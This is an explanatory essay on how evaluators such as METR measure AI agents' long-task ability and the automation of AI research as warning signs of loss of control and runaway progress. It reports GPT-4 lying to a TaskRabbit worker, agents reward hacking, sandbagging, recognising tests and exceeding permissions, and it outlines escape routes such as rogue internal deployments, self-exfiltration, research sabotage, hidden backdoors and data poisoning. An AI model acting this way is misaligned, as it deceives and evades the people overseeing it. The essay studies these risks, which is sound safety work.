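# Measuring autonomous AI capability and the automation of AI research as signs of risk

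## What is measured, by whom and why

Autonomous AI capability is the ability of an AI system to complete a task without a person steering it. Since 2023, a small number of nonprofits, government bodies and AI companies have measured it, mainly by giving AI systems tasks on a computer and recording which ones they finish. They also try to measure how much of the work of building AI is now done by AI systems. They treat both as warning signs of two dangers.

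One risk is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies the most advanced systems to learn whether their developers "are on track to lose control of them". Its staff mean losing control of systems that are broadly more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with human interests, which they think could happen without anyone intending it. Published definitions of loss of control differ on many points, even though California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now require developers to assess the risk.

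The other danger is that AI progress becomes too fast for anyone to manage. The usual scenario is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn, with little or no human work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. Nobody knows how likely this is. For a 2026 feature in The Indian Express, a journalist asked METR's researchers for the probability that such a runaway process would start that year, and their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%, even though they had the same data.

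### One task, step by step

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, described one such task in Filan's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). An AI system must improve inference efficiency, the speed and cost of running a trained model, by as much as a top machine-learning engineer could in a day. METR intended tasks like this to serve as warnings, so a system that matched the engineer would call for serious precautions.

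A language model only produces text, so it cannot do the job alone. An evaluator places it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model outputs a command, such as one to time the program. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then outputs its next command, which might open a file, change a function or time the program again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out. The model and scaffold together make an AI agent. A scaffold can be as simple as the one used in the first tests of GPT-4, which, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), was a loop that let the model execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself.

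If the agent makes the program 30% faster, evaluators need to know what a person would have achieved to interpret that result. They have skilled people do the same task and use their times or scores as the human baseline. Baselines can easily be misleading. A research engineer from Anthropic who tried METR's task spent the whole time on an ambitious idea that did not work, skipped the simple fixes, and scored zero. Had that been the only baseline, an agent with even the smallest gain would have beaten an expert. People and agents may also work under different conditions. Barnes described a task that a researcher could do on a laptop but an agent could not do from a data centre, because an outside service identified the agent as a bot and blocked it.

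The model might also have scored higher than 30% with a clearer prompt, a better tool, more attempts, or fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A success proves that the agent can do the job, but a failure may only prove that nobody found the right set-up. Results also depend on the scoring rule. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model scored 95% on a coding interview for research staff, but under a rule that counted a question as solved if any of a hundred attempts passed.

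In 2024 Barnes still had not ruled out that someone could get far more out of GPT-4 than anyone had so far, though the evidence was mildly against it. Her team had forecast how far the public would outdo its own GPT-4 tests after release, and the actual gains were at the low end of the forecast. She would have been more reassured if a model had failed even after fine-tuning on the key decisions in a task, such as whether an approach is working or it is time to start over. She doubted this would happen, since models trained on enough examples of a task usually do it about as well as people.

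### Long tasks, automated research and faster progress

Agent capability, the automation of AI research and the acceleration of AI progress are separate quantities, and a rise in one does not prove a rise in the next. METR expresses an agent's ability on long tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which it predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate. Automation of AI research is the extent to which AI systems in a given workplace do what human researchers and engineers used to do there. Acceleration means that AI progress across the field is faster than its earlier trend, whatever the cause.

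A laboratory's agents might go from managing one-hour jobs last year to managing ten-hour jobs like the one above while people still do almost all of the research. This could happen if its engineers distrust the output and redo the work, or if the laboratory has plenty of engineering but lacks good ideas about what to train next. METR saw something similar in a randomized trial in 2025, while time horizons were climbing. Software developers worked 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Researchers call the gain from working with AI uplift, and here it was negative. METR later estimated that the true effect had probably become a speedup of about 20%, The Indian Express reported.

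Automation can also grow without the agents becoming more capable. The same laboratory could keep its old model and use it for every five-minute chore, such as writing tests, launching runs and summarising logs. Software would then do work that used to fill a large share of the staff's day, but the longest job an agent could finish would be unchanged.

AI progress can also speed up without autonomous AI or automated research. A company that buys chips faster can train larger models and run more experiments with the same people doing the same work. Researchers are still studying how much of the existing trend comes from growth in computing power. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions a paper, co-written by one of its researchers, on how far a slowdown in that growth would slow the growth of autonomous ability. Conversely, a laboratory could automate half its engineering and still progress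 no faster than before if each new advance had become harder to find.

### What makes a warning sign useful

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the harm it warns of, early enough for people to act. METR wants such indicators because events could unfold too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious. A useful indicator has to change early, track the danger itself, and be hard to game, and existing tests have had trouble with all three.

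Pass-or-fail tests of the dangerous act itself tend to show progress late. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could copy itself and run independently, the model scored 0% across 100 trials, though it completed some of the substeps. Such a score can stay at zero for several generations of models and then jump, so results on the substeps give more warning than the overall score. Easy tests saturate, meaning that models solve them so often that the scores no longer separate one model from another. Barnes attributes this to people building benchmarks from questions that are quick to collect or label, which models can usually answer long before they can do the real work.

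Companies usually test a model shortly before they release it. Barnes, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, called this the wrong time because by then the company has a finished and very expensive model that outsiders could steal and its own staff want to use. She would rather have evaluators examine the strongest existing model before the company commits to the next training run, judge how far it is from a dangerous level of capability, and check again partway through that run.

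METR designs its tests by working backwards from a story of how something very bad might happen. Its staff list the activities that the AI system would have to carry out, turn an activity into a task that they can run repeatedly, and then turn that into a larger number of shorter and cheaper tasks. Each step leaves out part of the original activity. The most realistic version might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, and evaluators cannot let an agent pay real criminals for servers. Intuitions from testing people are also a poor guide. A medical exam score predicts fairly well how good a doctor a person will be, but it is much less informative for a model, because models have a different profile of strengths.

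Either a model or its developer can game a test. In the inference task, an agent could alter the timing script to report a better time without making the program faster. This is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the way the task is scored. A harder problem is a model that does badly on purpose. Barnes raised this with 80,000 Hours in connection with o1, an OpenAI model whose long reasoning outsiders could not see. Such a model might recognise a test for dangerous abilities and produce a mediocre result. She thought it unlikely that o1 did so, but she worried that the result would be the same whether the model was weak or was strong and hiding it, so the evaluator would learn nothing from the test.

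The Indian Express described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to outdo each other's time-horizon scores. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, argues that such measurement helps cause the rise it predicts, even if no company trains on the tests, and that on balance it adds to the danger. The writer admits to being unsure, and the claim is hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the chart. It does seem logical to me that once companies aim at a score, the score can rise faster than the abilities it is meant to measure.

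### From self-copying to AI research

In the first well-known test of this kind, OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to assess what OpenAI called power-seeking before it released the model in March 2023. ARC tested whether the model, running in a loop on a cloud service with a little money and an account with a language-model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces, and hiring people through the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating on its own, but it had tested only early versions and could not fine-tune them. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need experiments with the final version and with fine-tuning.

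In one famous episode, the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get a CAPTCHA solved, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the fuller record shows that the researchers supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring a worker. The model therefore did not devise the plan, as people often say it did, although it does appear to have come up with the lie.

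ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, set out to provide "early warnings of models with dangerous capabilities", according to *ARC Evals new report*, which announced the team's first public report. That report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself, and adapt to new obstacles in the wild. Later in 2023 the team left ARC and became a separate nonprofit, METR.

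Evaluators then shifted their main focus from self-copying to the automation of AI research, though they still test for self-copying. OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o covered both. The model scored 0% on self-copying. In tests of whether it could automate machine-learning work, it solved 19% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a collection of real software faults, and none of METR's machine-learning engineering tasks in ten trials. By late 2025 METR had combined its research on autonomous abilities and on automated AI research into one workstream. Chris Painter, METR's president, told The Indian Express that the most likely path to runaway improvement is through full automation of AI research, and that 2026 was the first year in which this felt possible within the year.

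### Who measures, and on what terms

METR had about 30 staff in 2026. Most of its funding comes from donations by The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Pew and Schmidt Sciences, individuals, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It also has a small paid contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that this rule makes hiring harder, because METR needs people who can judge companies' increasingly complex safety arguments and must compete with those companies for them on salary.

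METR does accept significant amounts of free credits for using the companies' models. The Indian Express wrote that the companies give these credits in exchange for help with testing, while METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Both can be true, since METR also uses the credits for its own research and engineering. The credits are still worth money, and a company could withdraw them.

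Access to models matters more than credits. Anyone can download the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen, and METR evaluated several in 2025 with no company involvement. Its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, were partnerships. METR described the early ones as informal pilots in a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, and added that it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments of access. Access also comes with secrecy, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

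Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and publishes a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, but Epoch AI's *Support us* also lists contracts with the British government and with large AI companies such as Google. It built its mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI.

The companies also test their own models. They have the final model, the right to fine-tune it and as much computing power as they want, all of which ARC lacked in 2023, but they have an obvious interest in the outcome. The outside bodies are not entirely separate from the companies or from one another. OpenAI used METR's tasks in its own tests of GPT-4o, and the AI Security Institute helps to fund METR and has used a METR dataset to check how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour. When several of these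 groups report the same trend, some of the agreement may come from shared tasks and data.

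## Why long-task ability is treated as a warning sign of loss of control

Evaluators care about long tasks because of an argument about what an AI system would have to do to escape human control and stay free of it. The argument does not assume that any existing system would try. It runs as follows:

1. Escaping is a long job. The system has to plan over many steps, recover when a step fails, obtain computers and money, and keep people from stopping it.
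2. Long tasks test some of the same abilities, mainly planning and recovery.
3. A system that fails long tasks is therefore unlikely to manage an escape.
4. Once a system succeeds at long tasks, evaluators can no longer clear it on that ground.

A model that cannot complete long tasks is unlikely to cause a loss of control, but being able to complete them does not show that a model would cause one.

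Long tasks are harder partly because errors compound. If a plan has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt, the agent completes the plan about 12% of the time. If it can notice each failed step and retry it once with the same odds, it completes the plan about 82% of the time, the same improvement as cutting the error rate per step from 10% to 1%. Short questions reveal little of this because they give an agent few chances to make mistakes and correct them.

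Step 2 is the weakest of the four. Researchers' lists of the abilities that loss of control would require also include deceiving people, working out what they believe, persuading them, evading monitors and recognising tests. A programming job that takes an engineer ten hours uses these abilities only slightly, if at all, so some evaluators test for them separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of self-replication and sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The institute found that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control are improving.

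### Routes out of human control

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed lists of routes to catastrophe, and it examined nine of them in a pilot report on sabotage risk (Anthropic, 2025). METR (2025) explained in its review that Anthropic used "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. A misaligned model is one whose goals conflict with the intentions of the people responsible for it.

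One route to loss of control is a rogue deployment inside the company that built the model. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An agent that does engineering work at an AI company already has access to the company's machines, and often permission to start jobs on them. It might launch copies of itself labelled as a training experiment and leave them running after its assigned job ends. The copies would not have to pay for computing power or pass an identity check, but the company's staff could inspect every machine and switch it off. METR concluded in 2026 that agents inside the largest AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

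An agent could also copy itself out of the company, which Anthropic lists as self-exfiltration. It would have to get the model's weights, the large files of numbers that make up the model, past the company's security. Then it would need hardware that can run them, a source of money, and somewhere else to run whenever a provider closed its account. METR calls the stage after the escape rogue replication. It resembles the self-copying that ARC tested for in GPT-4, but the system must also be able to keep people from shutting it down. This route looks more like a long task than any of the others, and most of it takes place among people and companies with reasons to block it.

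On other routes, the agent keeps doing the research that people assign to it but secretly sabotages some of it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6, which covered eight routes. Four are of this type: doing slightly worse than the agent could across many pieces of safety research, sabotaging particular pieces, hiding backdoors in code for later models to use, and poisoning the data on which the company will train future models. People would lose control later, when they trusted a new model because of research that an earlier model had corrupted.

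Time horizons are a poor guide to the risk of AI sabotaging research, because each act of sabotage might take minutes. The danger depends more on how much research people hand over and how closely they check it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who expect automated research to make it harder for people to understand and control AI, and others who see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

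### The inability argument

Developers turned steps 1 to 3 into a formal argument for releasing models. They borrowed the format from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a company must present a safety case, a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted this to AI by having the developer argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

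The simplest such case is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Clymer and colleagues break it into these claims:

- A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, has listed ways in which users or the AI system could cause the harm if nothing restrained them.
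- The red team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that cannot do them cannot carry out the listed strategies either.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out abilities of this sort.
- The system will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
- The red team is nearly as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems it stands in for.

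Clymer and colleagues thought the last claim could be hard to defend because a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for each task. A developer might have to argue that better scaffolds will add little, or promise to watch for them and reassess.

The inability argument was a common starting point in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses it to sketch a case for a system of that time. The sketch divides the claim of inability into capability red lines and, for each one, gives evidence that the system has not crossed it. The paper does not claim that such a case would be sufficient. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) later applied the argument to cyberattacks.

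A model that refuses a request may be fully able to carry it out, and rewording the request sometimes gets past the refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore seems wrong to group refusal with inability as "intrinsic" limits, and to offer a model's trained refusals as an example of why it cannot cause serious harm.

METR's late-2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, bases an inability argument on long tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate, with a range of 75 minutes to almost six hours. To estimate what OpenAI might have six months later, METR projected the growth of OpenAI's time horizons, allowed for the company having had equally able models in-house well before release, and took the upper end of the resulting range. This gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and most other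 ways of calculating it gave less than 20 hours.

So METR expected agents on this trend to fail at least half the time on tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours. One of its examples was setting up a service that runs a language model and survives hardware failures, which is close to what an escaped agent would have to do for itself. It expected agents to succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a quarter as long. From this and from agents' clumsiness outside tests, METR concluded that rogue replication was very unlikely in that period.

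The conclusion depended on there being no sudden break in the trend, and on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified, such as that no training had given the model an incentive to hide relevant information. The conclusion also did not cover sabotage. METR's staff had found it hard to decide which kinds to include, and they thought a convincing assessment might need much closer work with the developer.

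### Why the argument lapses

An inability argument no longer holds once the system passes the proxy tasks, and on software this happened quickly. METR reported in its account of the first half of 2026 that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. In February 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that the forecasts she had made on 14 January for the whole year already looked much too conservative. An argument that depends on a six-month margin is hard to maintain when a specialist's forecasts go out of date in one month. METR had foreseen some of this, writing after its GPT-5 assessment that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable.

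Clymer and colleagues expected developers' safety arguments to change as models improved. Developers would first argue from inability (the system can't do harm), then from control (monitoring and restrictions would stop a system that could do harm), and then from trustworthiness (the system could do harm but reliably behaves as intended). Eventually, people might have to defer to AI advisers that have earned their trust, because the systems would be too complex for people to judge.

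Anthropic's reports show that it is partway through this change. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the post introducing the 2025 pilot, says the company wrote the pilot as a rehearsal for a case that its own policy would eventually require. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic described defending a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones, then writing a couple of pages for each route on how the evidence fitted together. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities.

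Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 makes narrower use of the model's inability. It bases its argument on the company's experience with earlier models, tests of the model's alignment, and the claim that the model could not have undermined those tests. The model's limited reliability on complex tasks supports only the last claim. Anthropic used the same structure in its wider risk report of February 2026. The question had changed from whether the model could cause a disaster to whether it could fool the people checking it. Long-task ability still matters to the second question, but the answer now depends on the alignment tests being good.

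### Ability and intent

The most common objection to reading time horizons as a danger sign is that a system's abilities are no evidence of how it would use them. People would lose control in this way only if a system had the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so. Time horizons provide evidence only about the first.

A common argument is that a capable system with a slightly wrong goal might seek power without anyone intending it to, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. Wrong goals can arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That failure is far less serious than scheming to take over servers. METR's 2026 review found that agents facing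 hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

This weakens the inference from ability to danger, but an able system is still less reassuring than earlier systems that couldn't escape, because someone could instruct it to do so. Evidence about tendencies also becomes less reliable as models improve. Some models now recognise tests, and in some experiments models scored lower when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on them. Such deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, can also distort tests of ability, but evaluators can partly counter it by fine-tuning the model on the task. They have no equally direct way to find out how a model would behave if it thought nobody was watching.

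### Clean tests, resisting people and many agents

A test environment contains no adversary trying to stop the agent. METR noted that agents which solved many hour-long programming problems had also made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine and organising a simple party. It expected rogue replication to require much more reliability, because the agent would have to avoid detection by fraud-prevention teams and police. In the 2026 review it again found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries.

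In the 20-step plan, the agent's chances rose from 12% to 82% because it could retry failed steps. If a failed step alerts a security team, the agent may not get to retry, and its chances fall back towards 12%. A time horizon measured on tasks that allow retries therefore probably overstates an agent's ability to escape. This is tolerable, even useful, in a warning sign, because the warning comes before the danger. It becomes a problem if people treat the score as a measure of the danger itself.

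The size of the overstatement depends on the route to loss of control. An agent copying itself across the internet would be working in conditions far from those of a programming test, whereas one sabotaging research inside an AI company would be in conditions much closer to the test. It would be working in a code repository with familiar tools, among colleagues who expect it to be helpful.

The argument could also understate the risk by missing what many agents can do together. A time horizon describes one agent's attempt at one task. If a hundred-hour project can be split into a hundred one-hour pieces, with each agent leaving written notes for the next, no single agent needs a long horizon. Clymer and colleagues allowed for this by having developers first assess what each part of a deployment could do alone, then what the parts could do by interacting. Their example of a deployment was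 OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4 together with the human contractors who reviewed flagged outputs.

Dividing a long project among agents has limits. A person or agent has to find a good way to split the work, and errors in early pieces spread to later ones. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, which would make them worse at catching each other's mistakes than a group of different people. The notes that agents leave for each other also give monitors more evidence to find. Still, a developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm has to show that teams of agents would fail too, which a single agent's time horizon cannot establish.

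### The normal-technology view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that this will lead to loss of control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the risk that capable systems gain power from the risk that powerful systems escape control. People who fear superintelligence tend to see the first as unstoppable, so they try to align AI systems with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent capable systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe.

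Narayanan and Kapoor would keep AI systems under control mostly with ordinary engineering. Auditors can assess a system before and during use, and monitors can raise an alarm when it departs from expected behaviour. Circuit breakers can halt it automatically when it reaches a set limit. Access rules can give it only the resources its task needs, and designers can make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor see little value in requiring a person to approve every action, because either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses out to a less careful competitor.

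Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to want this control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be commercially useful. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it important decisions. On this view, a longer time horizon is not alarming in itself, and they would rather track how fast people adopt AI for consequential tasks.

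They treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as a case of misalignment, and they call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements removed the uncertainty.

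One objection is that a deceptive system would behave well in every low-stakes trial and misbehave only once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem that defenders can address by examining a system's internals, using other AI systems to detect deception, and adding many layers of protection. Their answer is reasonable, but it assumes that detection improves at least as fast as deception.

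A second difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to grant AI systems power slowly, as the systems prove themselves, but METR found that by early 2026 agents were already doing significant engineering work at the leading AI developers. These are the companies where an agent's permissions matter most for rogue deployment and sabotage. They may have good controls, but cautious adoption does not keep agents away from their sensitive systems.

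Some critics accept the economic half of the view but reject the half about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he thinks its risks are abnormal because new abilities emerge that even developers did not foresee. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many readers find their economic argument useful and their views on safety unconvincing. They answer that restricting models is costly and brittle, and that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They also point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which happens slowly. They are writing about people who misuse AI, but the same seems true of an agent acting without permission.

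In Clymer's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor make a control argument. They grant that a system may become very capable, but rely on restrictions to contain it. To support that argument, evaluators would have to test whether the restrictions hold when capable agents, or people standing in for them, try to defeat them. A time horizon does not measure this.

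## How automated research could speed up AI progress

The other danger is that AI progress becomes too fast for anyone to manage. This depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Economists have since modeled this loop mathematically, and in their models an explosion is not guaranteed. Progress can keep accelerating or slow down, depending on a few quantities that people can try to measure.

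### Automating part of the work

The simplest model leaves out the loop and asks how much faster research goes when AI does part of it. Suppose AI does a share f of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents can do 32 of a researcher's 40 hours of work ten times faster (f = 0.8 and s = 10), those 32 hours shrink to 3.2 and the other 8 stay the same. The job then takes 11.2 hours, about 3.6 times faster than before. Most of that time is spent on work that agents can't do, so doubling their speed would only raise the speed-up to about 4.2. Extending agents to 90% of the work at the original tenfold speed would raise it to about 5.3.

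Automating part of AI research has a limited effect on its overall speed, even if the automation is free and instant. If AI did half the work instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so research would go only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The share f is the fraction of research time that people used to spend on the tasks AI now does, which is easy to confuse with AI's share of output. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, which is a share of output. If writing code used to take a quarter of the research staff's time, and AI now did 80% of that work instantly, f would be 0.2 and research would go only 1.25 times faster.

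The formula can overestimate or underestimate the speedup. It leaves out the time people spend checking what agents produce. It also assumes that a laboratory keeps doing the same mix of work, but people tend to do more of a task when it takes less effort. A team whose agents can set up experiments with almost no human work may run many that it would previously have skipped. The share of work that AI does, f, can also grow. If AI did 80% of the work instantly, research would go 5 times faster, and at 96% it would go 25 times faster, so automating the last few tasks adds far more speed than automating the first few. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which automation overcomes the bottlenecks from the remaining tasks if it spreads fast enough in both software and hardware research. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

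### Computing power as a second input

AI research also needs computing power (compute), and more AI labour does not produce more chips. Most of the compute is used for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was used for final training runs.

How much a shortage of chips slows an automated laboratory depends on how far labour can replace chips. If careful thought can replace most experiments, the shortage hardly matters. If a laboratory already runs all its chips around the clock on well-chosen experiments, ten times as much labour may not speed up its research at all. Economists often assume something in between, giving each input a fixed weight based on its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training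 models went on researchers' pay. With a weight of one third, ten times as much labour would produce only about 2.2 times as much research (10 to the power of 1/3). Whitfill and Wu, two co-authors of the paper, had earlier tried to measure how easily one input replaces the other, but their results were inconclusive.

Better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, but only if the experiments can stay the same size. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. They call the evidence on whether experiments have to grow this way mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about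 what works in the largest models, but they already extrapolate from very small ones and might get better at it.

Gundlach and others found that software progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. If many improvements only help at a larger scale, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop benefiting from new improvements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that laboratories looked for methods that work at a large scale because they expected to have more chips. A laboratory that knew it would get no more chips might look for different methods and find them.

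Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. But the chips running those AI researchers would not be available for their experiments.

### When the loop sustains itself

While people do AI research, a company has to hire more of them to add researchers. Once AI does all the research, a company can also add researchers by improving its software. If software efficiency doubles, so that the same result takes half the compute, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

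Researchers express this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research work done so far). If r is 1.5, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power of 1/1.5, or about 1.59, to double efficiency again. The next doubling therefore takes 1.59 times as much work as the last one, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it, so it takes only about 79% as long. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, and even with twice the workforce it takes 35% longer. When r is exactly 1, the work and the workforce both double, so each doubling takes the same time.

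This table assumes full automation and a first doubling that takes six months:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The numbers also depend on the assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research. A shortage of compute could prevent this. If labour had a weight of only one third and the amount of experimentation stayed fixed, r would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate.

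Cunningham and colleagues call the case above the threshold self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it whenever AI contributes to its own development, and others only when the process is fully automated. Under their definition, full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, since r could be below one.

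Taken literally, the 1.5 row fits infinitely many doublings into about 29 months, which is impossible because each trip round the loop takes some time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time for one trip falls rapidly towards zero, and that such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Progress could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

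### Estimates of the threshold

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method and get a lower figure. When software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for a long time, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They assume that both have tripled each year, counting staff and experimental compute as research effort, so r equals 1, which is exactly the threshold.

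This result depends heavily on which estimate of software progress is used. The earlier estimates they list for yearly progress range from 1.5 times for small training runs to 10 times for the whole development process. If research effort still triples each year, those figures put r between about 0.4 and 2.1. Part of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things, but it is wide enough that r could plausibly be above or below one.

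All these estimates also come from years in which staff and chips grew together. This makes it hard to tell how much progress extra researchers alone would have produced, and full automation would mostly supply extra researchers.

### How strong the loop is now

People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also worked out how strong the loop would have to be today. They measure the ability of models with Epoch AI's capability index and follow one improvement round the loop:

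1. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
2. If each extra point raises research productivity by about 15%, those 4.5 points roughly double the research effort.
3. With r equal to 1, doubling the research effort eventually doubles software efficiency again.

A gain of more than 15% per point would therefore make the acceleration self-sustaining. The researchers estimated the actual gain by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, so the researchers conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain the acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

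Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, these gains would be only 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers may have more to gain from AI than these workers. But research as a whole benefits less than each person's own work, because it depends on compute as well as people.

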